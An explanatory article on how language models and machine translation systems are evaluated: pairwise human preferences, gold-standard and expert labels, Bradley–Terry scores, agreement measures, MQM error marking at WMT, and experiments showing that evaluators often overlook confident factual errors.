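# Pairwise Human Preferences and Gold-Standard Labels in Evaluating Language Models

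## Preference votes, gold-standard labels and how they are compared

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Much of what users ask has no answer key, so to compare models, evaluators often show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. That judgement is a pairwise preference, though some set-ups also allow a tie. With enough of these judgements, evaluators can use a statistical model to rank the language models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two unnamed models.

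The older method is to mark answers against a gold-standard label, a reference judgement that evaluators treat as correct. These labels are slower and more expensive to collect than preference votes, which are plentiful. The two methods can rank models differently, and whether they do depends less on how many mistakes voters make than on whether those mistakes tend to favour some models over others.

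### Why open-ended answers have no key

A chemistry quiz has an answer key, a maths problem can have a single number as its answer, and a programming task can have tests that the code must pass. But if the task is to write a letter of condolence, thousands of different letters would do, some better than others, and nobody can write them all down beforehand. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason for building the site that a definitive ground truth is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish for many complex tasks.

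Evaluators can still pay a professional to write one good letter, then score each answer by how close it is to that reference. This works while the models write worse than the professional, but once they write better, an answer can lose marks for improving on the reference. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators already preferred the models' texts to the reference texts on its tasks, which included news summaries and product descriptions.

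### Why people compare instead of scoring

Someone has to read the answers, but marks out of ten are hard to compare because some readers grade more harshly than others, and the same reader's standard drifts over an afternoon. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked people to vote for the better of two answers, since a harsh reader and a generous one can still agree on that. Some 90,000 people had voted on the site by January 2024, and Chiang and colleagues saw little hope of holding so many strangers to one grading rubric.

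Experiments partly support this. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers (such as how much of a box a circle fills) or to say which of two items had the larger number. To count errors the same way in both groups, they then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

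| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
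| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing had the lower error in every row. But search results and taglines have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. The tagline task most resembles judging a chatbot's prose, and its gap is two percentage points. The big gaps come from quantities like distance, which people are bad at estimating in numbers. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, found a clearer advantage for comparing on a matter of taste. Reliability between judges was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect, and judges finished each page about six seconds sooner when comparing.

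A pairwise comparison records which of two items is better, but not by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where the error per comparison is low enough to make up for the lost detail, and suggest first measuring that error on a few items with known answers.

A less obvious problem with pairwise comparison is that something irrelevant may decide between two answers that are about equally good. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with model judges, which are language models that compare or score other models' answers. When the answer a judge had rejected was rewritten to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93%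 of the time, but called a tie in fewer than 8% of comparisons. People may well be steadier than these models, but many of their votes are also between answers of nearly equal quality.

### What deserves the name "gold"

Votes need checking against something better. Evaluators use three rather different things for the purpose, and papers are loose about which of them they call gold. (*Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, uses the phrase for human raters' preferences between two answers.)

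A verifiable answer is a number, a fact or a passing test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to the automated reading of AI transcripts, notes that a program or one careful person can settle questions with such answers, whereas judging tone or harmfulness requires several raters because they will often disagree. A verifiable answer can be called gold-standard without reservation because anybody can repeat the check and prove that a wrong label is wrong.

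An expert's marks against stated criteria count as gold-standard labels only under certain conditions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a careful process. Senior experts write the standards, and a largely separate group of specialists, such as tenured scholars or journalists with decades on one beat, applies them to a range of model answers. When the specialists disagree on an item, a senior expert decides it, and when they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites that standard. Because the resulting label rests on stated criteria, a critic can point to one and argue that the marker misapplied it.

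*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on product data for online shops, restricts the term "gold" in much the same way. Gold labels are those that trusted domain experts have verified and adjudicated, with accuracy close to 100%, while labels based only on annotator consensus are silver. The paper classes its own labels as silver, with an estimated error rate of 2.1%, and warns users to treat gaps of a couple of points between systems as inconclusive.

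An expert's own preference is a different matter. A lawyer who reads two memos and says she would sooner send the second one to a client has given a valuable judgement, often the best one available. But there is no check on which it could come out wrong, and an equally good lawyer might pick the other memo. "Expert label" is the better term for it: a judgement by someone qualified in the task, which serves as the reference for cheaper judgements. (Every marking by an expert against criteria is an expert label too. The extra word "gold" has to be earned by the criteria and the adjudication.)

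*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks with one shared truth from tasks such as spotting hate speech, where the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. A majority vote usually brings the label closer to the truth in the first kind of task, but in the second it only describes the majority's view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that evaluators who force each ambiguous item into one "gold" label, and then choose a model judge by its agreement with those labels, can end up with a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one another method would have picked.

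### From votes to scores

Turning votes into a ranking requires a statistical method, if only because some pairs of models are compared often and others never. The standard method comes from psychology and the food industry. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each thing a person compares produces a sensation that varies around a fixed level, and that the person reports whichever sensation is stronger at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952, which gives very similar results in practice. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to taste tests and credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula for chess in 1929.

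In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor *i* has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}, \qquad s_i = \log \pi_i .$$

So each competitor has one score, $s_i$, and the difference between two competitors' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, and A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. To find the scores, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Bradley works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time.

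Leaderboards usually print the scores in points like those of the Elo system in chess. If *p* is a model's win rate, the share of comparisons that it wins, then its lead in points is

$$D = 400 \, \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

A win rate of 60% comes to about 70 points, and 55% to about 35.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes on Chatbot Arena. The two models' results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for such effects between related models barely changed the leaderboard order, so this failure looks fairly harmless for ranking.

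The 1952 paper already contains an example of a worse problem, in which pooling hides the judges' preferences. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Diet 1 won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. Diet mattered to both judges, but when their votes are pooled, the three diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, a spread well within chance. Someone who saw only the pooled scores would reasonably conclude that diet makes little difference to the taste.

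### Noise and bias

Voters make two kinds of error. Noise varies from one judgement to the next, while bias shifts judgements in the same direction each time. Averaging many judgements reduces noise but not bias.

With *n* independent votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A common rule is to accept a gap as real only if it is at least two standard errors, so the smallest acceptable gap is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% therefore takes about 100 votes. Distinguishing 52% from 50%, a lead of about 14 Elo-style points, takes about 2,500 votes, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000, which a popular website can collect.

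Collecting more votes does not remove a bias shared by the whole annotator pool, whether the pool consists of site visitors, paid crowd workers or professionals. Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into three parts: one from the item, such as an ambiguous sentence; one from the annotator's stable habits or gaps in knowledge; and one from the moment, such as fatigue. Adding annotators averages out the momentary errors. It also averages out personal habits, as long as different people's habits push their labels in different directions.

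Panels of model judges have the same limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that different model judges tend to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that the majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

### Measuring agreement

The usual way to vouch for cheap votes is to have experts judge some of the same pairs and report the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. The figure needs a baseline, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, supplies one:

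$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate one would expect if both judges kept their overall proportions but gave their verdicts at random. Suppose two judges each favour A in half of 100 pairs and agree on 75. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. They have covered half the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

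With the same 75% agreement, kappa drops to 0.22 if both judges favour A in 80% of pairs, because chance agreement is then 68%. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), two experienced researchers compared 400 pairs of dialogues between people and chatbots and reached a kappa of 0.83, which is good agreement.

### The same agreement, a different winner

Neither number is enough to establish whether the ranking is right. In an example with two models and 1,000 prompts, experts prefer model A's answer on 600 prompts and model B's on 400, so A is the better model by 60% to 40%. Low-cost voters then judge the same pairs, under two different assumptions about their mistakes.

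Suppose first that voters err at random on a quarter of the prompts, whichever answer is better. They correctly choose A on 450 of the 600 prompts where A is better, and wrongly choose it on 100 of the 400 where B is better. A still wins, by 550 votes to 450, but its lead is 100 instead of the 200 it would have had without errors.

Now suppose that voters are right 65% of the time when A is better and 85% of the time when B is better, perhaps because they like B's longer and prettier answers. A wins the vote on 390 of the 600 prompts where it is better and on 60 of the 400 where B is better. That gives A 450 of the 1,000 votes, so it loses the comparison.

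| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A where experts prefer A (600 prompts) | 450 | 390 |
| Votes for A where experts prefer B (400 prompts) | 100 | 60 |
| A's win rate (experts: 60%) | 55% | 45% |
| A's lead in Elo-style points (experts: +70) | +35 | −35 |
| Agreement with experts | 75% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.47 |

An evaluator who saw only the last two rows would call the two sets of voters about equally good. More votes would only shrink the error bars around 45% and make the wrong order look more certain.

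The arithmetic is general. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets it out for model judges and notes that it holds for win rates. Write $\theta$ for the share of prompts on which A is truly better, $q_A$ for the voters' accuracy on those prompts and $q_B$ for their accuracy on the rest. A's observed win rate is then

$$w = \theta \, q_A + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_B).$$

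If the two accuracies are equal and above one half, *w* always falls on the same side of 50% as $\theta$. Random error moves every win rate towards 50%, so establishing A's lead takes more votes (about 400 instead of 100), but the order does not reverse. If the accuracies differ, the result depends on the surplus of errors against one model. In the second case voters wrongly deny A 210 prompts and wrongly award it 60, a surplus of 150. Each surplus error takes one vote from A and gives it to B, so a surplus above 100 reverses A's lead of 200.

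A model judge and human raters can give different impressions of which model is better. *Aya Model* compared the Aya model with a safety-tuned version of itself on 200 English prompts, and GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 64% of them. Aya's win rate was 44.0% with the humans and 55.5% with GPT-4. Someone who saw only these win rates would think the humans preferred the safety-tuned version and GPT-4 preferred Aya, but the humans called more ties, so 44.0% doesn't necessarily mean that Aya lost on balance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found on Chatbot Arena data that ranking models by a model judge's raw verdicts can produce a different order from the human votes, though the order from GPT-4.1's raw verdicts was mostly right.

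Low agreement can also make a usable judge look bad. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) simulated judges that all matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The resulting ranking was much worse when the errors were concentrated on pairs far apart in quality. Errors on close pairs did little damage, since the outcomes of such pairs are close to 50/50 under the Bradley–Terry model. The same pattern appeared when real models judged school texts that teachers had compared for readability. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, Gemma-3-4B, a small model, gave the same verdict in only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker add that close pairs matter more when the competitors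 are the best current models, all of similar strength, as is usual at the top of a leaderboard.

An agreement rate alone therefore does not show whether a ranking is right. To find out, evaluators need to calibrate the cheap judgements to experts, which means measuring how they differ from expert labels and adjusting for the difference. (In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean how well a model's stated probabilities match actual outcomes.) In the example, anyone who knew the two separate agreement rates, 65% and 85%, could work back from A's 45% of the votes to the experts' 60%. Statistical corrections build on this idea. The overall agreement rate of 73% would not be enough, because it does not show which model the errors favoured.

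## Machine translation: crowd ratings against professional error marking

Machine translation researchers debated the merits of cheap and expensive judges long before chatbots arrived. Much of their evidence comes from a yearly contest at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, in which universities and companies translate the same unseen texts and people judge the results. Translation is a useful test case because a sentence has many acceptable translations, but a professional can still point to a word and show that it contradicts the original.

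### From ranking to rating

In the first contest, in 2006, the participants rated translations on five-point scales for adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency (how well the text reads). From 2008 to 2016, annotators instead ranked several translations of the same sentence, typically five. From 2017, WMT's official method was a scalar rating, in which annotators scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. Chatbot evaluators later made the opposite change, from scoring to comparing.

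*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the change to two papers. A 2013 paper reported that judges were more consistent on a continuous 100-point scale than on a five-point one, and a 2016 paper found that fluency ratings closely tracked adequacy ratings. Rankings also put systems at a disadvantage if they appeared mostly beside strong rivals, and correcting for that takes a statistical model whose scores are harder to interpret than a plain average (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, *Contrastive ESA*, 2026).

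The choice of raters was a bigger worry. WMT had a small budget, so it relied on researchers and crowd workers. For translations into English, crowd workers compared the machine's output with a human translation, called the reference, rather than with the original text.

Freitag and colleagues review the reasons people had by 2020 to doubt evaluations of machine translation. A 2017 study found that crowd workers were more forgiving of subtle errors than professional translators were. In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues announced that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality, but other groups showed that professionals could tell human translations from machine ones where crowd workers could not. Comparing translations with a reference was also a problem, because a correct translation can lose marks just for using different wording.

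### How error marking works

Freitag and colleagues proposed replacing the overall rating with a count of errors. They adapted a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which EU-funded projects had developed between 2012 and 2018. A professional translator works through a document in order, one segment (a sentence or a few) at a time, with the original alongside:

1. The translator highlights each stretch of text that contains an error, up to the five worst per segment.
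2. Each error gets a category. The main ones are accuracy (such as a mistranslation or an omission), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats.
3. Each error also gets a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. "Neutral" is for things the translator would merely have put differently, and costs nothing.
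4. A formula adds up the points: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for minor punctuation. If the text is too garbled to mark, the translator records a single "non-translation" error, worth 25.

The segment's score is the total averaged over the translators who marked it, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. No one gives an overall rating.

In an invented example, a system must translate the German sentence "Der Vorstand hat den Vertrag am Freitag nicht verlängert, weil die Zahlen fehlten", which means that the board did not extend the contract on Friday, because the figures were missing. The system writes "On Friday the board extended the contract because the figures were absent" and leaves out the final full stop.

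| Marked span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nicht" (in the original, lost in translation) | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| "absent" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

If a second translator marks the same errors and a third has no objection to "absent", the totals are 6.1, 6.1 and 5.1, and the segment's score is their average, 5.8. Another system might produce "The board has not extended the contract on Friday because the figures lacked." This translation has two minor grammar errors and scores 2. Someone who reads only English would probably prefer the first translation because it is smoother, even though it says the opposite of the original.

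These scores depend on the chosen weights. If a major error counted for only 1 point, the first marking would come to 2.1 and the two translations would score almost the same. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. They call the marked errors a "platinum standard" because anyone can reweight them to get a gold standard for a particular purpose.

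A gold-standard label needs stated criteria and a way to adjudicate disagreements. The translators had stated criteria, but nobody adjudicated their disagreements. Their scores were averaged, although some translators were stricter than others. For English–German, the strictest of six translators gave error scores 23% above the average and the most lenient 15% below. For Chinese–English, the scores ranged from 29% below to 26% above. These differences have little effect on a ranking, because each translator marked all ten versions of the documents assigned to them, so their strictness applied to all ten.

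### The 2020 contest, marked again

Freitag and colleagues applied the method to ten "systems" per language pair from WMT 2020, counting human translations as systems. English–German had three human and seven machine translations, and Chinese–English had two human and eight machine translations. Professionals marked each of the 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments three times. A separate group of professionals rated each segment three times on a scale from 0 to 6, and crowd workers rated each segment once on the same scale.

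The tables show each translation's rank under the four methods, in the order of the MQM results. A lower MQM score is better.

| English–German | WMT, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
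| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

| Chinese–English | WMT, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
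| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5= | 5 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5= | 6 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.41 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.85 |

All the WMT and crowd ratings here are scalar. Nobody chose between two translations, so the study cannot show whether crowd workers' pairwise preferences would have been wrong in the same way.

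Human P rises the most, from tenth to third. Linguists wrote it under instructions to reword an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues read its low WMT rank as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But that preference seems to extend well beyond crowd workers, because the WMT raters who put Human P last for English–German were a mix of researchers and translators. Crowd workers, using the 0–6 scale, put it fifth.

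Crowd workers produced the WMT ratings for Chinese–English and ranked Human B last of the nine translations they rated, whereas it ranked second of ten under MQM. They were comparing it with another human translation, so any difference in wording could count against it. When crowd workers saw the Chinese original and used the 0–6 scale, they still ranked Human B only seventh. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also reports that, on German–English texts from WMT 2022, crowd workers marked down human translations that departed from the reference and favoured literal machine output.

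The machines' errors were mainly in meaning. In English–German, machine translations received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the two ordinary human translations, but only about twice as many for grammar or awkward style. Human translators did worse on additions, which are words that the original does not support. Anyone can notice awkward style, but mistranslations are hard to catch without reading the original closely.

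### Who judges and how they judge

WMT's raters differed from the MQM translators in both training and method, so comparing those two columns can't separate the two effects. Crowd workers and professionals both used the 0–6 scale, so comparing their ratings on it shows the effect of training with the method held constant.

Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between WMT's ratings and MQM as low for English–German and negative for Chinese–English. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from their published average scores, with the MQM sign reversed so that higher is always better.

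| Correlation with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT ratings, 0–100 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The −0.7 correlation depends on one translation, Human B. Without it, the correlation among the eight machine systems is weakly positive, at about +0.3. WMT also had fewer than one rating per segment after quality control, and different systems had ratings on different documents, so some of the disorder in the WMT columns is probably noise.

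When professionals and crowd workers used the same rating scale, the professionals reproduced the MQM ranking almost exactly, but the crowd workers did not. For Chinese–English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and a human translation seventh. The crowd did quite well for English–German, where its only serious mistake was its ranking of Human P. The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd because each segment received one crowd rating and three professional ratings. Eight of the crowd's ten Chinese–English averages also lie within 0.12 points of each other, so their exact order means little.

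More ratings would not have fixed the crowd's main error, though, because it was one-sided. In English–German, crowd workers gave the best human translation 5.31 and professionals gave it 5.16, almost the same. For Online-A, the weakest machine system, the crowd's average was 4.85 and the professionals' was 3.32. Crowd workers gave nearly everything about a 5. If a rater overlooks errors, the translations with the most errors benefit, and those were the machines'. This bias hid most of the gap between human and machine translation. (MultiPref later asked crowd workers and experts to vote on the same chatbot answers.)

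The choice between quick ratings and error marking mattered much less when professionals did the work. Their 0–6 ratings agreed only moderately with MQM on single segments (a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5), but the differences averaged out over a thousand or more segments. Freitag and colleagues conclude that professional ratings are good enough for a contest like WMT, and that MQM is worth its cost when systems are close or developers need to know what is going wrong.

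The general MQM guidelines estimate that annotation costs about one dollar per segment for three annotators, or roughly $20,000 for 2,000 segments from each of ten systems. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller projects and found that a system ranking close to the full project's needs about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

They also tested automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations without human help, and nearly all of them correlated better with MQM than WMT's human ratings did. Developers who had been choosing metrics by their agreement with WMT's ratings had therefore been using a worse standard than some of the metrics themselves.

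### The same professionals, one translation or two

Freitag's professionals did not compare translations directly, so their results don't show whether experts judge better when they see two at once. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, using news translations from WMT 2023. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of systems of similar quality. Professional translators who regularly do MQM work judged the outputs in three settings. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. In the third setting they had five options, ranging from "much better" for one translation, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other.

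The same three people judged each translation in all three settings. To compare the settings, Song and colleagues converted every result to a win for the first translation, a win for the second, or a tie. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two judges. Alpha is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

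| | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

All six alphas are low. Trained professionals with a detailed scheme still often disagreed about which of two similar translations was better.

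Simply choosing the better translation raised alpha only slightly over marking errors in one translation at a time, by 0.02 for one language pair and less than 0.01 for the other. The only sizeable gain came from marking errors in two translations side by side in English–German. Comparison had a clearer advantage in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, but MQM leaves less room for it to help because the score is already tied to particular errors.

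Side-by-side marking made a much bigger difference to consistency. Two translations of a sentence often contain the same wrong phrase, and a fair marker should penalise both. In Chinese–English, the translators marked the same span in both translations 27% of the time when they worked on one translation at a time, and 68% of the time when they worked side by side. Averaged over both language pairs and several definitions of "the same marking", the gain was about 38 percentage points. Consistency also rose by nearly 20 points between systems that had never appeared together. This may be because seeing pairs sharpened the translators' idea of what counts as an error, or because they had more practice by the time of the side-by-side markings, which date from 2024, while the single ones date from 2023.

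Inconsistent marking creates false differences between translations. If a translator catches a mistake in one version but overlooks the same mistake in the other, the first version scores worse. That may be why single marking produced so few ties.

All three settings produced the same winner in nine of the ten system pairs. Song and colleagues estimate that plain choice costs about a third less than single error marking, so it seems like good value for someone who only wants to know which system is better.

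The exception was an English–German pair, Online-A and Online-Y. Online-A came out better by a statistically significant margin under both kinds of error marking. Under plain choice, Online-Y had a small lead that could easily be due to chance, and the translators called 37% of those comparisons a tie. Song and colleagues conclude that plain choice misses subtle differences in quality. Their results are more mixed, because in two of the Chinese–English pairs there was a clear winner under plain choice but no significant difference under single error marking. The translators may have been responding to real qualities that error marks don't capture, or to something superficial. The experiment had no gold-standard ranking that could show which.

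Plain choice has two clearer weaknesses. It leaves no record of what was wrong, so developers can't learn from it and critics can't check it. It also seems to get harder as texts get longer. In English–German, alpha fell from 0.31 on the shortest third of segments to 0.16 on the longest third. Side-by-side marking caught errors that the same translators had missed when marking one translation at a time. Song and colleagues found many such accuracy errors when they reviewed 50 Chinese–English segments from one system.

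### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT stopped using monolingual crowd ratings after 2022. Its main method is now Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is similar to MQM but cheaper. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT was already using ESA in 2024. The annotator marks errors as major or minor without naming a category, then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the annotator score more carefully.

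In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes the annotators as professionals, but their backgrounds varied considerably. Professional translators or linguists judged translations from English into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Estonian and Icelandic, and from Japanese into Chinese. Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague judged the three pairs involving Czech. Six other pairs, including those involving Russian and Serbian, were judged by a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual people with good records on the Toloka platform.

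Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included one. Professional translators or linguists judged six of the pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in all of them except Chinese. Other annotators judged the remaining nine, and the human translation reached the top group in one. This fits the pattern of 2020 but doesn't prove that the choice of annotators caused the difference, because the languages differ too. For example, machines are weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian, so it is easier for a human translation to reach the top group in those languages.

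Even error marks from paid bilinguals need checking. A translation researcher who re-examined the English–Serbian results found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators went over texts that WMT's annotators had already marked. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had found, while the annotators' marks covered only 21% of the translators'. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, and anyone who marks more will cover more of what others marked. But such a wide gap suggests that WMT's annotators still miss many errors. The crowd ratings of 2020 showed that missed errors favour whichever system makes the most such errors.

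Most recently, Zouhar and colleagues reintroduced comparison by testing a version of ESA in which professionals see several translations of the same document on one screen, mark the errors in each and score each from 0 to 100. On English–Japanese texts from WMT 2025, showing three translations at a time cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The typical gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Showing a translation beside a stronger one lowered its score by about half a point on average, while its position on the screen made very little difference. Annotators marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on screen (1.5) than with one (1.9), which is hard to square with Song's findings. Some of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking.

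WMT (2026) announced that it would use this contrastive human evaluation for all serious entries, without first removing weaker ones with an automatic metric. To keep the work manageable, it planned to show annotators weak systems less and less often as results came in. The findings paper is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. WMT explains that many of the 2026 language pairs have no human translations, and that the references that do exist are machine translations corrected by people or selected by software. Ranking these references against the systems would therefore no longer show how the systems compare with an independent human translator.

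## Confident wrong answers: two experiments on what evaluators miss

Crowd workers who rated machine translations in 2020 often gave high marks to sentences that read well but had the wrong meaning. People can make the same mistake with chatbot answers, which can be harder to check because there is often no original text to compare them with. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make sloe gin, for example, has to look up a recipe elsewhere or trust the answer. Two experiments, from 2023 and 2024, measured how often people trust wrong answers.

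### Which errors lower the score

For the 2023 experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, most of them by language models, that summarised news, described products or explained how to do something. They hired crowd workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them two texts at a time. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error:

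- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claiming opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error cost, by fitting the overall scores to the formula

$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k ,$$

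where $e_k$ is 1 if the second group found error *k* in the text and 0 if it did not, and $w_k$ is the number of points the error costs. They used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to exactly zero.

Six of the ten error types had some weight. Refusals had the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much less. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful text.

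Factual errors could have a low weight because people don't mind them or don't notice them. The regression cannot separate these explanations, because it uses the errors that crowd workers marked, which may differ from the errors in the text. Unreliable marks also tend to shrink a weight towards zero. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, so part of the difference in weight may come from refusals being easier to spot.

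A newer experiment suggests that people tolerate some errors even when they notice them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, deliberately false answers and refusals, all generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The order that Hosking and colleagues found therefore held for much newer models. Whether a system sometimes refused made no difference to how accurate participants thought its other answers were.

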